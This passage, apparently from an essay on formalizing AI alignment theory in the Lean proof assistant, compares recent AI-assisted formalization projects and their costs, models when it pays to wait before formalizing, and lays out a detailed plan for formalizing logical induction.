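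A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* calls counterlogicals "nonexistent objects" and thinks it will take philosophical progress just to list the properties they should have. The commenter thinks progress is possible, but warns that a version of the problem precise enough to work on might no longer have much to do with AI. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether questions about counterlogicals are even meaningful. A prover could help by showing that a proposed list of properties contradicts itself, but people would still have to choose among the consistent lists.

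### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

People who favor formalizing now can reply that theorists often don't notice how vague an idea is until they try to write it in Lean. Some of the best evidence comes from the Liquid Tensor Experiment. On December 5, 2020, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. They want to replace topological spaces, which mathematicians use to talk about continuity, with slightly different objects called condensed sets. The theorem states that certain groups are all zero, and without it condensed sets would not work well for analysis with real numbers.

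In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a result this basic. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong, because his earlier proof of a different conjecture had satisfied some top mathematicians before he learned that it contained a fatal mistake. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he made the challenge public because Johan Commelin, who later led the project, feared spending two years on it and then hearing that everyone already believed Scholze.

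The team reached its first big milestone in June 2021 and finished on July 14, 2022, about a year and a half after the challenge, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part, and Scholze helped with the mathematics throughout.

Checking his proof in Lean gave Scholze more than certainty that it was correct. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) quotes him calling Lean an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". While looking for the proof, he had been unable to keep all its objects in his head at once. In a progress report six months into the project, he said he had also learned why the argument works: it turns a problem about non-convex sets of real numbers into a convex problem about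 integers. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics, had guessed from the start that the benefit would come from making people spell out the details. He had also thought a computer check was very unlikely to succeed, and admitted in *Various Math Items* that he was wrong about that.

Commelin and Topaz describe several kinds of vagueness that a proof assistant removes. Authors leave out assumptions that everyone in their field makes, such as that all rings are commutative. Words also change meaning. In one classic book, a "smooth" function needs only a continuous first derivative, while most mathematicians today would require derivatives of every order. Alignment theory, much of which is in blog posts, probably has many problems like these.

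The team also worked well with unfinished definitions. Members would declare an object, put `sorry` in place of its definition, list the facts it should satisfy, and start using those facts immediately. They later had to change the definition of Ext, the construction that produces the groups in the theorem, so that it applied to sequences of objects as well as single ones. Proofs that used only the listed facts should still work after a change like this. So the possibility that a definition will change is not by itself a good reason to put off formalizing.

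But the team already knew what Ext was supposed to do, because it is a standard construction with well-known properties. Scholze and Clausen had also settled the newer definitions on paper before the work in Lean began. Their first notion of completeness for real vector spaces, which they called M-complete, looked reasonable, but combining two M-complete spaces could produce one that was not M-complete, so they moved to a weaker condition, p-liquid. Lean's kernel would have accepted M-completeness because it was a valid definition. Scholze and Clausen dropped it because they knew what properties they needed and it lacked one of them.

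With the provers of 2026, they might have found this out sooner by writing the definition and the theorem they hoped for in Lean and getting back a counterexample. Formalizing can therefore help theorists choose concepts, provided they can say what a concept is for. Logical induction meets this condition because it has a precise definition and a list of properties that follow from it, and someone who formalized it might well find a missing assumption of the kind Critch had to correct. The definitions of infra-Bayesianism have changed over the years, but it has theorems that any new definition ought to preserve. Most of learning theory is already standard. Counterlogicals and "safe" have no agreed list of requirements to test a definition against, so the case for doing the informal theory first is very strong for them.

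Scholze's experience may also be hard to repeat now that AI can formalize proofs quickly. He learned about his own proof over many months of helping people formalize it by hand. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and a theorist who receives a finished file that quickly may learn much less from it.

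## The case for waiting until machines can do the formalizing

If Claude can put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, theorists could reasonably wait to formalize their work. Formalization gets easier every few months. A future prover that needs logical induction in Lean could translate the paper that week, with much less effort than the job would take today. A theorist who spends a month writing Lean now loses a month of theory to work that a machine may soon redo anyway.

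This has already happened to Kevin Buzzard's Fermat project and to a team, including Sidharth Hariharan, that in 2024 began formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. The team wrote a detailed blueprint and was gradually translating it into Lean. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that Gauss, an AI system from the startup Math, Inc., then helped finish the eight-dimensional case in five days. Hariharan, whose team had planned to turn part of the project into a student's undergraduate thesis, told Scientific American that AI is "disruptive."

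The team's early work wasn't entirely wasted, because Gauss could use it. But Math, Inc. then gave Gauss only the paper for Viazovska's result in 24 dimensions, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. The second case is better evidence for waiting, because nobody had to prepare anything.

### What recent projects cost

Before AI, large formalizations took years. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) lists five years for the four color theorem and eleven for the Kepler conjecture. People took a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem, while a stronger version took three weeks with AI.

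More recent projects differ in size, method and how much people checked. In January 2026, *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (Freer, 2026) announced a project that one person had completed with Claude and GPT models. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) used thousands of AI agents to formalize a graduate textbook in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Some of the same researchers at Meta then built ATLAS, a Lean library drawn from 26 textbooks, which Ahmad Rammal described in the talk *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*.

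*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports formalizing a logic textbook with much more human help. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where people bring their own AI agents to shared projects, including a textbook on bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options whose rewards they must learn. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that formalizes one theorem and its proof at a time.

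| Project | Lines of Lean | People, agents and time | Money | How they judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's theorem | 43,500 | One person with AI models, just under three months | Not given | Three separate proofs had to reach the same intermediate result |
| Combinatorics textbook, 500 pages | 130,000 | 30,000 agents, one week | About $100,000 | AI reviewers checked the mathematics and the code |
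| ATLAS, 26 textbooks (June 2026) | 500,000 | Thousands of agents; time not given | Not given | AI judges compared statements with the books |
| Logic textbook | 85,000 | Experts spent about six person-months alongside AI agents | Not given | Experts reviewed and rewrote the code |
| Bandit algorithms textbook | 151,000 | Six agents, 13 days | $400 in subscriptions | People confirmed the main definitions and statements |
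| AIProver | One theorem at a time | No human help during a run | $0.32 to $1.55 per attempt | Lean and a separate check of meaning |

Chen and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that the cost of formalizing a textbook fell 250-fold between March and the summer, or halved about every two weeks. The March figure of $100,000 is an estimate for metered use of a model, while the summer figure of $400 is the price of two monthly subscriptions. The books also differ in difficulty, and the later project had newer models and better software for coordinating them. Still, a small research group can now afford a project of this size.

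Anthropic gives similar evidence from a large project and a small one. The Fermat formalization used about six billion output tokens (pieces of text that a model writes), which Jana and colleagues consider beyond a typical academic budget. But Anthropic researchers also formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days using three personal subscriptions.

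The logic textbook project shows that human work may cost more than the AI. Feng and colleagues tracked more than 600 issues and themselves rewrote about 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. In one case the agents left a condition off a logical rule, then kept attempting proofs that this mistake had made impossible. The team reports proving 86% of the theorems and lemmas, though by another count in the same paper only 81 of 145 have complete machine-checked proofs.

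Part of the difference between the two textbook results comes from the choice of book. Gloeckle and colleagues picked a book whose subject was mostly missing from Mathlib but whose definitions could all be built easily from what Mathlib had. The logic book defines its own formulas, proofs and proof-search procedures from scratch, and it often introduces an assumption in passing, many pages before using it. Alignment theory is probably more like the logic book, because alignment theorists also define their own objects and write for readers who already know the background.

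### How OpenAI produced its ten results

OpenAI's ten results of August 1, 2026 followed the order that people who favor waiting would recommend. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model first found the arguments, people then used the model to prepare manuscripts, and the model formalized each argument in Lean only after that. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no leftover `sorry`.

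OpenAI's wording gives roughly $2,000 as the total cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions, though Simon Willison read it as the cost per problem. The figure excludes the formalization and, as far as anyone outside the company knows, the problems the model failed to solve. The only figure available for the formalization is an elapsed time of one week, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) found in the details attached to the Lean files.

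The results cover many subjects, including dense sphere packings, error-correcting codes, infinite groups, quantum games and arithmetic circuits. OpenAI does not mention building a library for any of these subjects before the model started. Several results are in complexity theory, where Freer and Subramanian judged Lean to be behind other proof assistants. The model could use Mathlib for the basics, and it presumably wrote any missing specialized definitions as it worked.

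So neither the discovery nor, apparently, the formalization required an existing formal library of the subject. But the subjects did have definitions on paper that specialists had agreed on, often for decades. This example is therefore less encouraging for a theory whose authors still disagree about its definitions.

Other evidence counts against building libraries in advance. In April 2026, Min and colleagues wrote that no existing method attempted to formalize a theory's basic definitions and the tools for working with them. They named numerical analysis, the study of approximate calculation, as a subject where this would be the main work. By June, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) described using a coding agent to formalize a textbook in a branch of the subject that Mathlib barely covers.

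Machines now formalize single papers too. On July 31 a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize a new algebra paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). The model worked day and night for eight days and formalized almost all of it. Mayer's agents also formalized one of Kosoy's earlier inequalities along with the new results on copying and interleaving. They stated the other comparisons that the formal proofs used from the literature as assumptions. A prover can therefore work without a whole theory in Lean by formalizing the part it uses and assuming the rest, as long as someone keeps track of the assumptions.

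### How long to wait

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast the cost of formalizing falls and how much the formal version would be worth in the meantime. Suppose formalizing a theory costs C dollars today, the cost halves every h months, and having the result is worth b dollars a month. Someone who waits t months pays C × 2^(−t/h) and gives up b × t in benefits.

At first, waiting reduces the cost by C × ln 2 / h dollars a month, where ln 2 is about 0.693. If b is at least that much, any delay loses more in benefits than it saves, and the work should start now. If b is smaller, the best time to start is when the savings from waiting have fallen to b dollars a month, which happens after h × log₂(C × ln 2 / (h × b)) months.

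Take a job that costs $20,000 now, with the cost halving every six months. The threshold is $20,000 × 0.693 / 6, or about $2,310 a month. If the formal version is worth only $1,000 a month, the best wait is about 7 months:

| Start | Cost of the work | Benefits given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| After 7 months | $8,900 | $7,000 | $15,900 |
| After 12 months | $5,000 | $12,000 | $17,000 |
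| After 18 months | $2,500 | $18,000 | $20,500 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured b for a piece of alignment theory and the projects above are too different to give a reliable value of h. But the calculation shows that a falling cost justifies only a limited delay. In this example, waiting 18 months is slightly worse than starting today. A faster fall in cost wouldn't necessarily justify a longer wait. If the cost halved every three months, the threshold would double, but the best wait at $1,000 a month would be slightly shorter, because the cost would become acceptable sooner.

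The formula also assumes that the whole cost falls. Suppose instead that $15,000 of the $20,000 pays a theorist to choose and check definitions, and only the other $5,000 gets cheaper. The threshold then drops to about $580 a month, so a formal version worth $1,000 a month is worth starting now. The logic textbook suggests that the human share can be large. That share may also shrink as models improve, but there is much less evidence for that than for the falling price of proofs.

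Waiting can't save much when formalization is already cheap. Formalizing the bandit textbook cost $400 in subscriptions, and for a job of that size the threshold is $46 a month. People who want to wait would then have to argue that the formal version is worth almost nothing until a prover needs it, rather than point to the savings.

That is plausible for Kosoy's question about copying and interleaving, which Mayer's agents could translate as soon as they started, but less so for a proof that other people are already using. On the second day of formalizing the algebra paper, GPT-5.6 Sol found gaps in two of the original arguments, which it then repaired. Several independent AI reviews of the ordinary text had missed them. A formalization in 2019 would probably have exposed the gap in Critch's theorem too. For a theorem like that, b includes the work that people might otherwise build on a mistake.

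The benefits may not arrive at a steady rate either. The student who proposed question banks expected provers to be most useful during a short period. If so, losing months at the start of that period would do far more harm than losing the same number before it. The case for waiting would then also be a case for preparing precise questions in ordinary prose, which take little effort to write and will not go out of date when models get better at Lean.

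### Code that other people can't use

Waiting is less attractive if machines produce proofs but no definitions that anyone can build on. The mathematician David Bessis made this complaint about the Viazovska formalization in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), calling it an "orphaned 200,000-line blob" with no intelligible interface, meaning no clear set of definitions and basic facts for later work to use. Math, Inc. (2026) reported that Gauss had already cut the code from a peak of 500,000 lines in a cleanup, and promised to work with library maintainers to keep it usable.

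Bessis called the missing work "canonization," a term he borrowed from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich. It means turning a one-off formalization into library mathematics that is general and fits with everything else in the library. This often requires changing the definitions, and sometimes the theorem. Bessis thought AI systems could do almost none of it, and that people might not want to do it once the credit for the first formalization had gone to a machine.

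Bessis's own career illustrates why definitions matter. He is best known for settling a conjecture about reflection groups, but he values two definitions from an earlier, unpublished paper more highly. One of them was the main ingredient in his proof of the conjecture, and the language he had introduced later appeared in a 700-page book. Alignment theory depends on its definitions at least as much as Bessis's work did. People wanted a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for its own sake, but they would want logical induction in Lean mostly to state and prove further results about it.

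Experts who review machine-written Lean have made similar complaints. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), reviewers found that definitions were the weakest part of one largely autonomous formalization. The agent wrote whatever definitions the current proof needed, and its later proofs repeatedly unfolded them. It could address specific items the reviewers listed, but the definitions did not noticeably improve.

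*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) looked for the same problem by counting. It compared Mathlib and two smaller libraries that people review with four that AI systems wrote. In ATLAS, which had grown to 1.8 million lines, 37% of declarations are marked "private", so no other file can use them, compared with about 1% in Mathlib. Declarations that the rest of the library uses exactly once make up 61% of ATLAS's text and 31% of Mathlib's, so much of ATLAS consists of steps toward one result.

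Some of the difference comes from what the code is for. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, and these are about as long-winded as the machine-written ones. But only 3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain the whole difference. Asher and Pellegrino have not yet tested whether their counts match what library maintainers mean by quality.

But after examining the Fermat proof, Buzzard said that machine-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". The proof has many layers and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems that Claude proved. Rammal reports that someone solved an open problem from Lean's official evaluation set by reusing material from ATLAS. Bessis wrote before the Fermat proof, so his judgment of what AI can do is probably out of date, but the expert review and the census suggest that the problem remains.

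If provers are the main users, clumsy code may not matter much, because a machine can read 200,000 lines and rewrite them from scratch if necessary. Shared definitions would still matter. Two provers that formalize infra-Bayesianism separately might define an agent in slightly different ways. Nobody could then combine their theorems without proving the definitions equivalent, and a person would have to check both versions. Formalizing a theory only when someone needs it therefore saves work at first, but can add more checking each time someone formalizes it again.

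### Theories that few people know

The most impressive figures for machine formalization come from textbooks and famous theorems. Textbook authors define nearly everything they use, and models have seen many other accounts of the same material. A model has much less help resolving an ambiguous definition when the theory appears only in one paper and a few long posts.

Research mathematics is harder to translate than textbook material. Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a test in which the best agent produced Lean that compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements, but only 11.2% matched the meaning of the original. Feng and colleagues gave 17 models passages from their logic textbook along with the Lean code that each passage relied on, and the best model succeeded on 20.3% of the formalization tasks. But that test counted an answer only if an automatic checker could confirm that it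 was equivalent to the experts' version, so some of the failures may have been reasonable translations.

AIProver's results are more encouraging. It was tested on 771 theorems whose proofs had no public Lean version that an agent could copy. Claude Code alone gave a complete proof of the right theorem for 41.9% of them within four attempts. With AIProver as an add-on, the figure rose to 79.8%, at an average of $1.55 per attempt. But the theorems came from a textbook and an established library for another proof assistant, so they were not obscure. There is still little evidence of how well a machine would translate an infra-Bayesianism post.

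Missing assumptions were one of the main reasons that experts had to step in on the logic project. A theorist who decides to wait can help with this without learning Lean, by gathering a theory's scattered definitions into one document, stating every standing assumption beside the theorem that needs it, and adding examples that the definitions should include or exclude. Later models and human readers could both use this document. It would be very similar to the condensed article that, under the Manifund proposal, someone would write before any Lean.

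### Tau Ceti

In some projects, people make the plans and machines write the code. The largest is Tau Ceti, a public Lean library that two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib are helping to start. People write and review its roadmaps, which set out what to formalize and in what order. AI systems write all the Lean and review each other's contributions. Following rubrics that people have written, the AI reviewers look for wrong or empty statements and judge whether the code is general and easy to reuse.

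By November 2026 Tau Ceti had 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. On some of Asher and Pellegrino's measures, it is closer to human-reviewed code than ATLAS is. Declarations used only once make up 42% of its text, about the same as in a human-reviewed physics library. But 14% of its declarations are private, a much higher share than in Mathlib. Human plans and adversarial review may have made Tau Ceti more like human-reviewed code, but their effect can't be separated from those of size and subject using the census.

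The people who run Tau Ceti expect trust in its definitions to come later, as other theorems build on a definition and connect it to the rest of mathematics, rather than from an AI reviewer's approval alone. This standard is sensible, but it favors popular subjects. A definition of a martingale, a basic object in probability, will soon have hundreds of theorems that depend on it, while a definition from agent foundations might have three.

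Tau Ceti also excludes recent research. It covers what graduate students at a specialist conference might be expected to know, and it welcomes roadmaps for the background that a research project needs. Alignment theorists could therefore ask Tau Ceti for the missing parts of probability, computability or game theory and keep their own definitions in a separate project.

*Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) is a smaller example that that separate project could follow. People chose the definitions, conventions and target theorems in a specialized part of algebra, and AI agents wrote all the Lean. The agents also had to record every approach that failed, with a counterexample where they had one, so that later agents would not repeat it.

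A Tau Ceti roadmap is mostly ordinary text with a small amount of Lean. A theorist who knows what a definition is supposed to do could write a roadmap this month and leave the formalizing to whichever model is cheapest when that work begins.

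## What it would take to formalize logical induction

Logical induction is probably the easiest of the four theories to write such a roadmap for. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds the theory on a single criterion. The same criterion appears in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same five researchers, and in Levine's survey of September 2026. The original paper is about 130 pages and includes detailed proofs, so a model would have relatively little to guess.

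Textbook probability theory is too demanding here because it requires you to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a true mathematical statement follows from anything. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain of the digit without calculating it. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) instead treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market, and counts them as reasonable if no fast trading strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk.

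### The criterion, step by step

The bets are settled by a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set Dₙ of sentences on each day n. You can think of Dₙ as everything proved so far, and each day's set includes the previous day's. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A world labels every sentence true or false. On day n, a world is plausible if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It doesn't have to get any other mathematics right. Until the process has proved something about the digit of π, some plausible worlds make it a 7 and others don't.

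A market is a program that gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 on each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents represents a probability of 40%.

A trader is a sequence of orders, one for each day. The order for day n covers finitely many sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy or sell. The formula can use prices from any day up to and including day n, along with rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and the operation 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. Every such formula is continuous, so a small enough change in price changes an order only slightly.

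A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence that is true in that world. Shares it has sold without owning count as negative holdings.

Suppose the deductive process has not settled a sentence φ, and its price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. One trader buys a share whenever the price is low and sells it when the price is high:

| Day | Price of φ | Order | Cash afterwards | Net worth if φ is true | Net worth if φ is false |
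|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | Buy 1 | −$0.40 | $0.60 | −$0.40 |
| 2 | $0.60 | Sell 1 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 3 | $0.40 | Buy 1 | −$0.20 | $0.80 | −$0.20 |
| 4 | $0.60 | Sell 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

The trader never risks more than 40 cents, and it gains 20 cents every two days whether or not φ is true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. This trader exploits the market even if nobody ever proves or refutes φ.

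Now suppose the price stays at 50 cents and another trader buys one share every day. After n days its net worth is n × $0.50 if φ is true and −n × $0.50 if φ is false. If the process never settles φ, the trader's possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't exploit the market. But if the process proves φ on day 10, the worlds in which φ is false stop being plausible. The trader's lowest plausible net worth was then −$4.50, on day 9, and it can keep buying shares worth $1 for 50 cents forever. The market can prevent this only by raising the price of φ toward $1.

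A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its order for day n in time polynomial in n. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

Once a Lean file has defined the objects involved, the last steps are short:

```
def plausibleWorths (D : DeductiveProcess) (P : Market)
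    (T : Trader) : Set ℝ :=
  {x | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausibleWorlds (D n), x = netWorth W P T n}

def Exploits (D : DeductiveProcess) (P : Market) (T : Trader) : Prop :=
  BddBelow (plausibleWorths D P T) ∧ ¬ BddAbove (plausibleWorths D P T)

def LogicalInductor (D : DeductiveProcess) (P : Market) : Prop :=
  ∀ T : Trader, EfficientlyComputable T → ¬ Exploits D P T
```

Mathlib supplies `BddBelow` and `BddAbove`. A person has to read and check the rest of the definition, because a misplaced quantifier could make the criterion wrong and the file would still compile.

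### Building a market that no trader exploits

The main theorem is that every deductive process has a logical inductor that a program can compute. The construction takes about nine pages.

Start with a single trader, and suppose the program that sets prices can see its order for the day. The program could raise the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lower the price of anything it wants to sell. For each sentence, the rule is

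new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, so the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader orders nothing, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither order can make a profit in any world. For instance, if a trader orders 3 − 5p shares at price p, the price is 60 cents, where it orders nothing. If it orders one share whatever the price, the price is $1.

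The argument fails if a trader's orders can jump as the price changes. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at every possible price. If a trader's orders instead vary continuously with the price, and it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, then there must be a price in between at which it orders nothing, and the market can choose that price.

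Because Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, the program tries combinations of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the day's order can earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The theorem guarantees that the search will end. Over all days the trader earns less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market.

The market has to withstand every efficiently computable trader, though, and there are infinitely many. The construction combines them into one firm and must keep reckless traders from bankrupting it. Each trader gets a budget of b dollars. If it could already have lost that much in some plausible world, it has to stop. Otherwise the construction shrinks its order as needed to keep its possible losses within b. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 is down 70 cents in some plausible world and places an order that could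 lose another 60 cents there. It has 30 cents left, so it can place only half the order.

Nobody knows in advance what budget a successful trader needs, so the firm runs every trader k with every whole-dollar budget b and multiplies the orders by 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the firm's total loss to $2. If trader k could exploit the market with budget b, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of the trader's unlimited gains and would exploit the market too. But each day the program sets prices against the firm's combined order, so the firm can't exploit the market, and therefore no trader on its list can either.

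The firm also needs a program that lists the traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead list pairs, each with a program and a polynomial. On day n, they run the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid order by then, the firm uses that order, and otherwise it uses the zero order. This list includes every efficiently computable trader.

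### What a Lean file would have to contain

Logical induction appears to have no public formalization. Levine's survey reports Lean work on proof-based cooperation between programs but mentions no Lean version of logical induction. A file covering the main theorem would need roughly the following.

| Ingredient | What someone has to write | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and worlds | Formulas built from a countable set of atoms, and truth assignments | Routine |
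| Deductive process and market | Growing finite sets of sentences, and daily prices | Routine |
| Orders | The language of formulas, with a proof that each one is continuous | Routine |
| Net worth, exploitation and the criterion | Definitions like those above | Routine to write, but an expert must review them |
| Fixed point | Brouwer's theorem for a cube | Available, at least outside Mathlib |
| Budgets | Proofs that no trader overspends and that careful traders trade as before | Laborious |
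| The firm | The $2 limit, and a finite formula for the infinite sum of orders | Laborious |
| Computability of the market | A proof that a program can carry out the whole construction | Laborious |
| List of programs | A numbering of all programs | In Mathlib |
| Polynomial time | A definition, plus theorems about combining fast programs | Definition in Mathlib, general theory largely missing |
| Arithmetic | Peano arithmetic and its proofs | Available in a separate library, but needs adapting |

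Brouwer's theorem shouldn't cause much trouble. The Lean game theory library already has a proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, and the standard proofs of that result use Brouwer's theorem or Kakutani's generalization of it.

Polynomial time is a larger gap. As of 2025, Mathlib had a definition of it for Turing machines but almost no theorems about it, and lacked a proof that running one polynomial-time program after another still takes polynomial time. OpenAI's Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture presumably had to include some of these theorems, because the usual definition of NP-hardness uses polynomial-time translations between problems, but work written for one theorem may be hard to reuse.

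The main theorem doesn't need arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the atoms could be bits from a webcam, in which case the market would learn to predict the video. Results about particular theories or about programs do need arithmetic. *Foundation*, a Lean library for mathematical logic, already has first-order arithmetic and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but someone would have to adapt it because logical induction treats a sentence such as "every x has property P" as a single atom. That atom has no relation to "3 has property P" until the deductive process outputs an axiom that connects them.

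Formalizing the proof in Lean would also expose small omissions. The theorem covers every deductive process, including one that contradicts itself. After the contradiction appears, no plausible worlds remain, so the budgeting formula, which takes a minimum over plausible worlds, needs either a separate case or a convention for an empty set. The theorem is still true in this case, since a trader with no plausible worlds left can't gain without limit. The paper also assumes once, at the start of a long section, that the theory is consistent, and a Lean file would have to include that assumption in every theorem that uses it.

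*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for economics and computation that would be a good model for organizing the file. The library keeps each paper's formal statements together and follows the paper's proofs as closely as possible. People check the translation between paper and Lean with help from a language model. With the same organization, a reader could compare the Lean version of logical induction with the original paper, theorem by theorem.

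### Polynomial-time traders or any list of traders

The main design decision is how to represent the traders. A faithful copy of the paper would define efficiently computable traders as programs that run in polynomial time. Anyone could then compare the Lean theorem with the published one, and the Lean theorem would apply to exactly the same markets. But this definition needs the missing theory of polynomial time, and its details are easy to get wrong. For example, the time limit must be polynomial in the day number n itself, whereas complexity theorists usually measure time against the number of digits in the input. One million has only 20 binary digits, so under that convention a trader on day one million would have far too little time, and the criterion would become much easier to satisfy.

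The alternative is to leave computation out and prove the following theorem:

> For any deductive process and any sequence of traders T¹, T², T³, …, there is a market that none of them exploits.

The proof uses the fixed point, the budgets and the weights, but no Turing machines. It could also replace the language of formulas with arbitrary continuous functions. An AI prover could probably start on this version today. This version would also show how general the method is, since Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework isn't tied to polynomial time and would also work with linear-time traders.

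There are only countably many programs, so the efficiently computable traders form a sequence, and this version of the theorem gives prices that none of them can exploit. But it doesn't show that any program could compute those prices. Logical induction is supposed to describe a reasoner that could exist, so a theorem without computability leaves out much of what made the original result interesting.

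A compromise would be to require a program that lists the traders, and to prove that another program can compute the market. The file could then start with primitive recursive traders. A primitive recursive function is one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins. Mathlib has a well-developed theory of these functions, and a program can list them all. They include every polynomial-time function and many that take far longer to compute.

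Every polynomial-time trader is primitive recursive, so a market that no primitive recursive trader can exploit is a logical inductor in the original sense. The argument needs no other fact about polynomial time. Such a market would be even slower than the original, but the original already has an "abysmal runtime", in the paper's words, and nobody intends to run it.

This shortcut proves that a logical inductor exists, but proving something about every logical inductor is harder. For example, one theorem is that prices always converge to a limit. If they didn't, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. This would contradict the criterion, but only if the trader is efficiently computable. In the paper, the trader's order for day n consists of 3n + 2 short equations, and Garrabrant and colleagues just observe that a program could write these down in polynomial time. In Lean, someone would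 have to describe such a program and count its steps. Most of the other theorems also depend on traders like this one, and some of those traders have to run time-limited searches to find which of their bets the deductive process has settled.

This work can wait if the file lists what a class of traders must be able to do, such as remember its past orders, and proves that prices converge for any class with those abilities. It would then be clear which abilities each theorem uses. If no class had all the listed abilities, Lean would still accept the theorems, but they would apply to no traders. Proving that the primitive recursive traders have all the abilities would rule this out. It seems better to begin with a general class of traders, use the primitive recursive ones as the first example, and add polynomial time when there is a library for it.

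### What to ask a prover next

The prover should first be asked for theorems that the paper already proves, because they test the definitions. Convergence is a good first choice, since an obvious version of its proof is wrong. A trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares and then 1,000, makes money every time. But it also risks more every time, so its possible losses have no limit and it doesn't exploit the market. If a prover could prove that this trader exploits the market, the definition of exploitation would be wrong.

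Formalizing the proof of provability induction would test the definitions further. This result states that if a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. The market therefore comes to assign high prices to the program's outputs long before the deductive process can confirm them.

Open questions could follow, such as the trade-off between how fast a logical inductor runs and how quickly its prices approach their limits, which Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying. They also prove that for theories such as Peano arithmetic, no computable function bounds how long each theorem's price takes to get close to $1, so a prover asked for a general formula would only rediscover that result. It would be better to fix a simple family of sentences and a class of traders, such as linear-time ones, and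 ask for a bound.

Other questions concern relaxed criteria, because the present one rejects some prices that look ideal. If prices put every theorem at $1 from the first day, a trader could sell one share a day, each in a new theorem with a longer proof than the last. Every share it sells is worth $1, so it never makes any money. But if 50 of the theorems are still unproved, there may be a plausible world in which all 50 are false, and in that world the trader is $50 ahead. The trader's highest plausible net worth grows with the number of unproved theorems, so it exploits the prices even though they were right from the start.

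Researchers have considered a weaker criterion that allows prices to stay constant. According to an unpublished result, which a collaborator credited mostly to Sam Eisenstat, any single rule that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. Such a rule sets the prices based on the deductive process's output so far. The collaborator was recalling the result from memory and thought there might have been further technical conditions, so it would be a good target for a prover once someone has written down the weaker criterion. A Lean file could prepare for it by stating the main theorem for a single rule of this kind, which the existing construction already provides.

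Some newer variants replace Brouwer's theorem with Kakutani's, which applies when each point has a set of acceptable responses. *Market Logic I* uses it for a market that sets prices to avoid any risk of loss. *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* uses it to give sentences different prices under different assumptions, which might eventually help with counterlogicals. At one point the sketch assumes that some set of values satisfies all its constraints. Once someone had written the constraints in Lean, a prover could try to determine whether such a set always exists.

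## Infra-Bayesianism and the risk of fixing definitions too early

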